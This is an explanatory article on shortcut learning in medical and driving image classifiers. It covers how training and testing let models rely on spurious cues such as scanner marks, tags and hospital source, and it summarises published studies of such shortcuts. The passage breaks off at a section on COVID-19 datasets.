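# Shortcut learning in medical and driving image classifiers, and how their safety is tested and argued

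## How image classifiers are trained and tested

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image, or an object in it, to a category such as "pneumonia" or "pedestrian". Hospitals use classifiers on X-rays and other scans, and driver-assistance and self-driving systems use them on camera images of the road. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples, so developers do not write the decision rule themselves and cannot simply read it from the trained network. A classifier may therefore score well by using a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on a cue that fails in the conditions of use. The usual training and testing methods both allow this.

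### Learning from labelled images

Developers train an image classifier on images paired with the right answer, called the label. They want the model's average error to be low over every image it could be given, but they cannot collect all those images. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that they instead reduce the average error on the images they have, called the training set, and treat it as an estimate of the average error over all images.

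Image labels can be unreliable. Much research on chest X-rays uses two American collections, CheXpert (224,316 images from Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (377,110 from a Boston hospital). A program extracted the labels for both from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces one report in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the program mishandled the negation and recorded pneumonia.

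For each image the network computes a probability for every category. A loss function turns this output into a penalty. The most common one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The training loss is the average over all n images:

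L(w) = (1/n) × Σ loss(output for image i, label i)

Here w stands for the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) adds a penalty on large weights to discourage extreme solutions.

An algorithm called gradient descent then lowers the loss, L. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and how steeply. It shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L, then repeats the process. In practice, each step uses only a few images. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four chest X-ray collections, using eight images per step and going through the training set up to 50 times.

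An image's content affects the loss only through the network's output probabilities. If two networks give identical probabilities for every training image, their losses are equal, even if one responds to the texture of the lung and the other to a letter that a technician's marker left in the corner. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes this as a problem of supervision, because a single label per image gives the model no information about which features are essential to the category and which merely accompany it. The label "pneumonia" applies to the whole picture, including the corner and any tubes that cross the chest. The penalty on large weights does not help either, since it does not depend on where in the image a pattern lies.

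### Training, validation and test sets

A network with millions of weights can lower its training loss by storing individual images, so its score on the training set reveals little about new ones. Developers therefore divide their data before they start. The training set determines the weights. The validation set serves for choices between versions of the model, such as when to stop training. The test set stays untouched until the end and supplies the score that the developers report. Rafferty and Rajan divided each collection 80/10/10 in this way and kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. (Medicine uses the word "validation" differently as well: external validation means testing a model on data from places or times that supplied none of its training data.)

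Rafferty and Rajan also split by patient, so that no person's X-rays fell into more than one part. Without this, a network can do well on the test set by recognising patients from the training set. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, suggest that faulty patient splits may be one reason so many published COVID-19 models, often with accuracies above 99%, turned out to be unusable in clinics.

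Apart from such precautions, the split is usually random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that training and test images then come from the same distribution, and that a model that has merely memorised its training images will fail on the test set. But a random split also puts everything peculiar to the collection into both parts. If a fifth of the training images in some category carry a printed mark, about a fifth of the test images in that category will too, and a labelling program's recurring mistakes will be as common in one part as in the other. Such a test cannot distinguish between two decision rules that both fit the collection.

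Researchers often name shortcut learning after Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of people who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

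Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that had the same fault, as it happens with pictures of horses. They examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test scores. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag in a lower corner, which nobody had noticed. One model, of an older type that is not a neural network, depended mainly on the tag: its "horse" output weakened sharply when the researchers cut the tag away, and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari the output changed from "car" to "horse". The other model, a neural network, barely reacted to the loss of the tag. Good test scores had given no hint of the difference. (The neural network had a fault of its own. It identified some aeroplanes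 by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.)

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised a test called "Name That Dataset", which gives an idea of how much the images in one collection have in common. Researchers mix images from several collections and train a classifier to name the source of each. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three very large collections of web images and got 84.7% accuracy on unseen images, where guessing would give 33.3%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. A network could separate these only by memorising individual images, which soon became infeasible as the number of images grew. A random split into training and test sets is the same kind of draw, so both sets share whatever features identify the collection.

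Researchers disagree about what reveals which collection an image came from. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the signal comes from the images' original resolution, which leaves faint traces when software resizes them. They point out that a tiny network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on Liu and He's task while human participants averaged 45.4%, which would be odd if the task required understanding content. When they instead grouped the images by content, using features from an existing model, the collections became almost inseparable. They acknowledge that this result depends on what that model's features capture. The dispute matters less here because a classifier can use a resizing trace like any other pattern in the pixels.

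Networks can also identify the source of medical images. Dack and Dai took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections, gave them the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the corners where markers usually appear. A network still identified the collection with about 99% accuracy (chance would be 25%), and it did nearly as well when they removed everything except the heart and lungs. They standardised the images after each hospital had done its own processing, so traces of the kind that Saleknia and Sabokrou describe may well survive. The result establishes that information about the source is available to a pneumonia classifier trained on these images, but it does not prove that the classifier would use it.

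### Scores, thresholds and predictive values

A classifier for one disease produces a score for each image, and its developers choose a threshold above which the score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so moving the threshold improves one measure at the expense of the other, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* notes.

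Researchers compare models without fixing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC does not measure whether the chosen threshold is sensible.

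Patients and doctors usually need a different number. Once the classifier has flagged somebody, how likely is it that the person is ill? This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. Take 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
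| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds 90 of the 100 diseased people and raises 990 false alarms. Of the 1,080 people it flags, 90 are ill, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who really are healthy, is 99.9%. In general, with prevalence p,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

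If 20% of the same number of people had the disease, the same classifier would produce 1,800 true alarms and 800 false ones, and its predictive value would rise to 69%. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) therefore recommends using predictive values for screening people, and sensitivity and specificity mainly for describing how a test compares with a reference standard.

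Medical textbooks treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of a test that do not change with prevalence. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* limits this to cases where the reference standard is the same and the settings and populations are similar. Image classifiers often fail to meet that condition. Rafferty and Rajan set each model's thresholds on validation images from its own collection and kept them unchanged for the others, as a hospital installing a finished product would often have to do. A ResNet50 trained on CheXpert had an average specificity of 0.79 on CheXpert's test images but 0.32 on MIMIC-CXR, where it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the negatives. Sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. A better threshold could not have fixed the problem, because the AUROC also fell, from 0.83 to 0.56.

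The falls in score were widespread but uneven. The best network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an AUROC of 0.944 there but only 0.646 on CheXpert. Two networks trained on CheXpert had nearly equal scores there (0.828 and 0.816) but scored 0.590 and 0.880 on PadChest. That last gap may be partly due to chance, because PadChest had only 48 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) after filtering. A test set of one tenth would contain about five of them, and a score based on five cases has a very wide confidence interval, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. Differences in patients and labelling will also have lowered some scores, so the falls do not measure shortcuts alone. Even so, a network's score on the collection it was trained on was a poor guide to its performance on others.

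### Where the classifier sits

The harm an error causes depends on how the classifier's output is used. In a clinic, a classifier used for triage sorts the queue of scans. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the need for this with a radiologist who has thousands of chest X-rays to get through and wants to quickly find those that may need a closer look. A classifier can also flag suspicious scans or regions as a second check on the radiologist's reading, or assist during the reading by showing a score or a marked area next to the image.

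The classifier's errors in the screening example have different consequences in each of these roles. In triage, it usefully moves 1,080 scans to the front of the queue, where disease is eight times as common as in the full set. The ten diseased people it missed wait longer, but a radiologist still reads their scans. If every flagged person instead went straight to further tests, 990 healthy people would be tested unnecessarily. If nobody read the cleared scans, the ten people with missed disease would be sent home undiagnosed.

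In a vehicle, the classifier is one step in a process that repeats many times a second. Detection finds the objects in the camera image and draws a box around each, and classification assigns each a category, often in the same network. Tracking matches the boxes from one frame to the next to estimate each object's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object is likely to go over the next few seconds, which depends partly on its category, since a cyclist moves differently from a parked trailer. Planning then chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Many vehicles also have radar or lidar, which measure distance directly and can detect an object that the camera network missed.

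Engineers usually score detectors by recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value). Specificity has no natural counterpart because there is no obvious way to count the patches of empty road that a detector correctly ignores.

The chain can tolerate some mistakes. For example, a tracker can keep following a pedestrian if the detector misses her for a frame or two, provided the detector finds her again in the next frames. The tracker helps much less when the cause of the error persists. If the detector missed her because of the background behind her, the cause would persist because the background changes little from frame to frame. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car travels 7.5 metres during half a second of missed detections.

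Some newer systems replace most of this chain with one network that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving, and the loss measures the distance between the proposed path and the one the driver took. A path used as a label gives even less information than the label "pedestrian" about what in the scene should have determined it. Unless the designers keep intermediate outputs, the system also has no pedestrian detector whose sensitivity testers could measure, so they have to judge the driving itself.

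## What a shortcut is and why training produces it

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules. Most rules do not fit the training images. Of those that do, some fail on a random test set. Shortcuts fit the training images and pass the random test, but fail on images that differ systematically from the training data. A rule that also works on those images is the intended solution.

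Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network that they trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, stars were at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted these images: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The researchers concede that the choice of the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", so whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what its users want it to do and where they want it to work.

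### Neighbouring problems

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. Some of the terms differ in meaning, though, because they describe the data or the training procedure rather than the learned rule.

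Overfitting, unlike a shortcut, lowers the score even on a random test set. For example, an overfitted network may output "pneumonia" for one training X-ray because of an old rib fracture that only that patient has.

Distribution shift can lower a classifier's score even if it has not learned a shortcut. If a clinic uses an older scanner with blurrier images, a classifier that relies entirely on the lesion will miss small lesions.

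Label leakage means that the image contains information that came from its label. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion they judge to be cancerous, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin classifier that relied strongly on such markings. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the image does not show, and it will be missing when the classifier is used to help a doctor judge a lesion. Leakage describes how the cue got into the image, and a classifier that depends on that cue has learned a shortcut.

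A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on a random test set. The stars and moons are an example, since three rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural conflict, where a model needs the misleading cue to get the best score on the collection. All well-trained models should then share the same fault, whereas under underspecification, two models trained identically may behave differently in use.

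D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in some of the random numbers used at the start of the final training stage. The ten AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected because the new-camera test set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but they still found a difference in a statistical test that accounted for the sizes (one-sided p = 0.007). Their evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied between versions by more than chance would explain in only one of the four skin types they tested, and they call that analysis exploratory.

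### How a hospital links the image to the diagnosis

Many shortcuts originate in confounding. Disease changes what an X-ray shows, but so does the hospital, because each hospital has its own scanners, markers and software. The hospital also affects how likely a serious diagnosis is, because a specialist centre sees more serious disease than a local clinic. As a confounder, the hospital creates an association between a scanner's mark and the diagnosis, although neither causes the other.

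The classifier receives only the image and must infer the diagnosis from it. It can do this directly, by recognizing a visible effect of the disease, such as a lesion. It can also use the mark to identify the hospital and then predict the diagnosis from that hospital's usual rate of disease. This indirect method can't distinguish between patients within one hospital, because the hospital is the same for all of them. It can mislead in a new hospital, where the equipment and patients are different.

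Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw a more general version of the diagram, in which a confounder influences two labels, such as a disease and the patient's sex, and the image reflects both. In their experiments, how much the models relied on the second label depended on how strongly the training data linked it to the first. Confounding therefore makes a shortcut possible, but a network trained on confounded images may still rely on it very little.

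### A worked example

Suppose half of the training images show disease. A scanner mark appears on 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of all images. A lesion is visible in 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones, so it agrees in 80%. Among images with the same diagnosis, the mark and the lesion occur independently.

An ideal learner, one that knows all these percentages exactly, would compute the log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health) as

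log-odds = 2.20 × mark + 1.39 × lesion

Here "mark" and "lesion" equal +1 if the cue is present and −1 if it is absent. The weights are ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the mark and ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the lesion. The classifier outputs "disease" when the weighted sum is positive. Since the mark has the larger weight, it determines the output whenever the two cues disagree.

| Per 1,000 images | Training hospitals | Hospital where the mark is random |
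|---|---|---|
| Mark and lesion both right | 720 | 400 |
| Mark right, lesion wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Mark wrong, lesion right | 80 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Classifier correct | 900 | 500 |
| Lesion alone correct | 800 | 800 |

The classifier is 90% accurate in training. In a hospital where staff put the mark on half of all images at random, its accuracy is 50%, although the lesion alone would give 80%. Its reported confidence is also too high there. When the mark and the lesion agree, it assigns its answer a probability of 97% but is right in only 80% of those cases. In a hospital that never uses the mark, the sum is always negative, so the classifier clears every patient and its sensitivity is zero.

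This classifier's average cross-entropy loss on the training hospitals is 0.25, while a classifier that used only the lesion would have a loss of 0.50. More images from the same hospitals would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the percentages are known exactly. This is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the model that scores best on the collection must use the spurious association.

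*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of such an association by dividing the share of a category's images that carry the cue by the share of all images that carry it. A result of 1 would mean no association. The mark scores 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the lesion scores 1.6. We cannot tell from these scores which association is spurious, because that depends on what happens outside the collection.

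*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real networks that closely resembles this calculation. The networks had to separate low handwritten digits from high ones, and each digit was coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of one group of training images, 80% of another, and only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training produced 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, whereas a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test. An ideal learner would also have relied on colour, so this result does not show that networks have a special weakness for shortcuts.

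Such a weakness would appear when the intended cue is more reliable than the shortcut. If the lesion agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of images, the lesion's weight would be ln 19 = 2.94. An ideal learner would then follow the lesion whenever the two cues conflicted and keep its 95% accuracy in any hospital where the lesion was equally reliable, but networks do not always do this.

### Simplicity bias

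In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the categories using that cue. The simplest cue needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side and all negative examples on the other. In their complex cues, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

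Gradient descent starts from small random weights. Changing the weight on the simple cue slightly in the right direction improves the output for almost every example. A similar change to a weight on a banded cue helps the examples in some bands and hurts those in others, so the effects largely cancel and the weight hardly moves. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a small network and a cue with three bands, the weight on the simple cue grows while the weights on the banded cue stay close to their starting values.

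Shuffling the values of one cue between examples breaks its link to the label, which shows whether a trained network used that cue. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex cues made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and each predicted the label perfectly. Four standard image networks trained on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck likewise relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

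An ideal learner could also have relied only on the simple cue in these tests, because that cue was perfectly accurate. Shah and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a test in which the simple cue was only 95% accurate and the seven-band cues were still 100% accurate. The networks again relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple cue, networks of the same kind learned the seven-band cues and reached 100%. With the simple cue present, the networks scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training set, so they must have memorised many of the examples where the simple cue was wrong instead of learning the seven-band cues.

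These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". It provides one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can harm a subgroup even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because the subgroup's images are more complex for the model.

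### Gradient starvation

Simplicity can explain why a network learns one cue first, and the training loss helps explain why it doesn't learn the better cue later. With cross-entropy loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The gap is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99, which is fifty times smaller. Once the network has learned a fast cue, the images that cue gets right have very little influence, so the network has almost no gradient from which to learn a second cue that would mostly help with those same images.

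*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and described it for frequent and rare features within one category. Pezeshki and colleagues later analysed a simplified case, a very wide network with two categories and two features whose learning is linked. They proved that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

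They also showed the effect on points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units first learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight boundary could barely separate the two groups. After this change, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several common ways of penalising complicated solutions restored the curved boundary.

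Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network trained on the book can get every move right by learning the arrows, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant cue also holds in use, because it keeps the network from fitting weak, accidental patterns.

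A scanner mark that agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images is a less extreme case, because the other 10% continue to influence the weights. A large network can memorise these exceptions, however, and they then do nothing to prevent the shortcut. Delzer and Bender warn that a network can easily overfit a small group of exceptions in this way, and the training scores in Shah and colleagues' last experiment fit that account.

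Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It classified 94.6% of all photographs correctly, but only 40.4% of those of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because blond men were so rare that an ideal learner would also have required stronger evidence before labelling a man as blond.

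### Predictivity and availability

To separate what a network does from what the data justify, researchers need an ideal learner as a comparison. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, provide one. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, the share of examples in which the cue alone gives the right label, from its availability, which covers whatever else makes a model more likely to use it. A cue may be more available because it is large, for example, or because the network can extract it with little processing. They then define

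shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance here measures how much more closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut cue than the intended one. Hermann and colleagues define bias as the reliance beyond that of an ideal learner. The ideal learner with the scanner mark therefore has a bias of zero, even though it fails in the next hospital. Geirhos and colleagues' definition would still count its rule as a shortcut.

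In experiments on artificial data, the intended cue had a predictivity of 90%, and multiplying the shortcut cue's values made it more available. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the available one. When the shortcut cue had a predictivity of only 85% but was 64 times as strong in the input, the networks still over-relied on it, and networks with more layers did so more. Linear models, which have no hidden layer to bend the decision boundary, showed little bias. In a version with images, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive.

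For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derived how a cue's availability and predictivity trade off. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ is the distance of each category's average from the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 80% to μ = 0.84, so the 80% cue outweighs the 90% cue once it is about one and a half times as available. The derivation rests on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

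Their most realistic test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird a 99% reliable cue and varied how often the background matched it. As matches became more frequent, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. One reason backgrounds so often become shortcuts may be that they fill much of most photographs.

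Outside such experiments, the two properties are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. The measure could also miss one shortcut when the network learned another faster. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained identically except for their random numbers can learn different shortcuts. Availability and simplicity make some rules more likely, but they do not determine which rule a particular network learns.

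### When relying on a correlate is legitimate

Delzer and Bender describe the field's common aim as models that rely on causally relevant features. That aim works well for a scanner's mark but less well for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, point out that widely used X-ray collections often contain images taken after treatment. Networks can learn to rely on the drain and are then less accurate for untreated patients.

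The disease caused both the drain and the visible change in the lung, so causation alone does not separate the good cue from the bad one. The drain is a bad cue because it appears only after a doctor has made the diagnosis that the classifier should help with. It would be a good cue for a program that searches an archive for past cases of collapsed lung.

Age is a harder case because it can be a real risk factor and is partly visible in an X-ray. In the earlier screening example, a flag from the same classifier meant an 8.3% chance of disease at 1% prevalence and a 69% chance at 20%. If 1% of younger patients and 20% of older patients had the disease, a classifier that took age into account would give better probabilities than one that ignored it. Doctors use age in the same way. But the association between age and disease has to hold among the patients the hospital will use the classifier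 on. A radiologist who then adjusts the classifier's score for age will also count the same evidence twice.

Even when age has a stable association with disease, a classifier that uses it needs stronger evidence in the image before it flags a young patient, so it will miss more of the young patients who are ill. Müller and Berens treat a patient's sex as a confounder when the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and they warn that reliance on sensitive attributes can make decisions unfair. Boland and colleagues caution that methods for separating out such attributes often assume they are entirely irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. Both concerns can be valid for the same attribute. A hospital may have to accept probabilities that are less accurate on average to get more equal sensitivity across age groups, or the reverse.

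Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but that losing those surroundings harms their accuracy much less than it harms a classifier's. A driver expects pedestrians at a crossing but would still recognise one on a motorway. A detector can reasonably use the crossing as a cue too, provided that the person's outline outweighs it when the two conflict. In the terms of the worked example, a context cue with a weight of 1 next to an outline with a weight of 3 changes the detector's confidence but never its answer.

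Expert practice is also an incomplete guide, because developers of medical systems may want to improve on human performance, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that this may require patterns that no radiologist uses. A developer who wants to keep such a pattern needs evidence that it still predicts the disease in the hospitals where the classifier will run. That evidence must cover patients who have the disease without the pattern.

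## Documented shortcuts in medical imaging

A network may be able to identify an image's source, or score lower at a new hospital, without having relied on a shortcut. Studies provide better evidence when they change the suspected cue, or its association with the disease, and measure the effect on the model's output. The studies below vary a good deal in the strength of their evidence. All of them tested research models on existing images, and none followed patients whose care depended on a model's output, so they document faulty decision rules but not injuries.

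### Hospitals, departments and scanners

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also more liberal, because the program that labeled its images from radiology reports recorded pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

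A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its AUROC on images from Indiana was 0.815.

This is possible because the AUROC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case ranks higher, with ties counting half. In the pooled test set, the two cases in a pair usually came from different hospitals. The reported figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gets about 74% of the pairs right without using anything in the lungs. It ties on another 25%, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and got 0.861.

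A hospital would have learned little from the pooled score about how well the network would work on its own patients. For each test set, the researchers chose a threshold that detected 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. At these thresholds, the jointly trained network correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of the images without it in the pooled set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

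The pooled score could be high even if the network had not learned to use the hospital as a cue. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images, which could not have learned to tell the hospitals apart, also did better on the pooled set (0.862) than on either hospital's images alone (0.802 and 0.717). Perhaps it rated the NIH images as healthier overall.

Zech and colleagues settled the matter with an experiment. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how they divided the cases between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group:

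| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, NIH and Mount Sinai | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals used for training, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so a fixed difference in how sick the patients looked cannot explain the increase. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but weaker evidence that doing so made them worse in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases of pneumonia. The confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with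 the one for the network trained on equal rates (0.645 to 0.819).

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right were especially influential, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source as NIH with at least 95% certainty.

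Confounding can also arise within a single hospital. Another network classified Mount Sinai's portable X-rays as coming from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and got all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency images right. The researchers found the reason only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and contained distinctive text.

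That perfect score shows that a network can detect the department, but Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model used it. Using it would have helped the model little, because the pneumonia rates were fairly close, at 41.1% of inpatient images and 32.8% of emergency images. On the scale of the earlier worked example, where the scanner mark had a weight of 2.20, an ideal learner would give the department a weight of 0.18, compared with 1.88 for whether an image came from Mount Sinai or NIH.

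Even two machines of the same model may leave different traces in their images. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique combining light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. The images came from four devices and two studies of peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). A network identified the individual device with 100% accuracy, and when the researchers made device and disease coincide, the disease classifiers used the device's signature. With only four devices, the study is weak evidence of how common such signatures are.

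In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately tied cues to labels to see which cues networks would learn. They used breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients from one American university hospital. All the patients had cancer, so the task was to separate image slices that contained a tumour from slices that did not. For one dataset, the researchers took tumour slices only from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and tumour-free slices only from 3-tesla scanners. They kept this link between field strength and label in the validation images and removed it from the test images.

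ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy on the validation images and 52% on the test images. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 99% and 55%. Without the planted cue, the same two designs scored 77% to 82% on the test images. According to Won and colleagues, people cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. A radiologist looking through the training images would therefore probably not have noticed the problem. Turning the images in one category upside down had a similar effect, with accuracy of 100% in validation and 52% on the test. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results for both cues.

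Other cues had little effect. Won and colleagues linked the label just as strictly to the patient's ethnicity, to menopause and to the type of surgery planned, yet test accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%. Smaller training sets may explain some of the lower accuracy compared with the datasets without planted cues. All these cues predicted the label perfectly in training, so their effects must differ because a network can extract some of them from a slice more easily than others. Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction availability. A developer who finds a strong association in the patient records therefore cannot assume that the network has used it.

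### Datasets assembled from separate sources

Many developers of COVID-19 classifiers accidentally built datasets similar to the one Won and colleagues deliberately designed, in which every positive image came from one kind of machine and every negative image from another. Early in the pandemic, the developers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they collected positive images from one source and added negative ones from an older public collection. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

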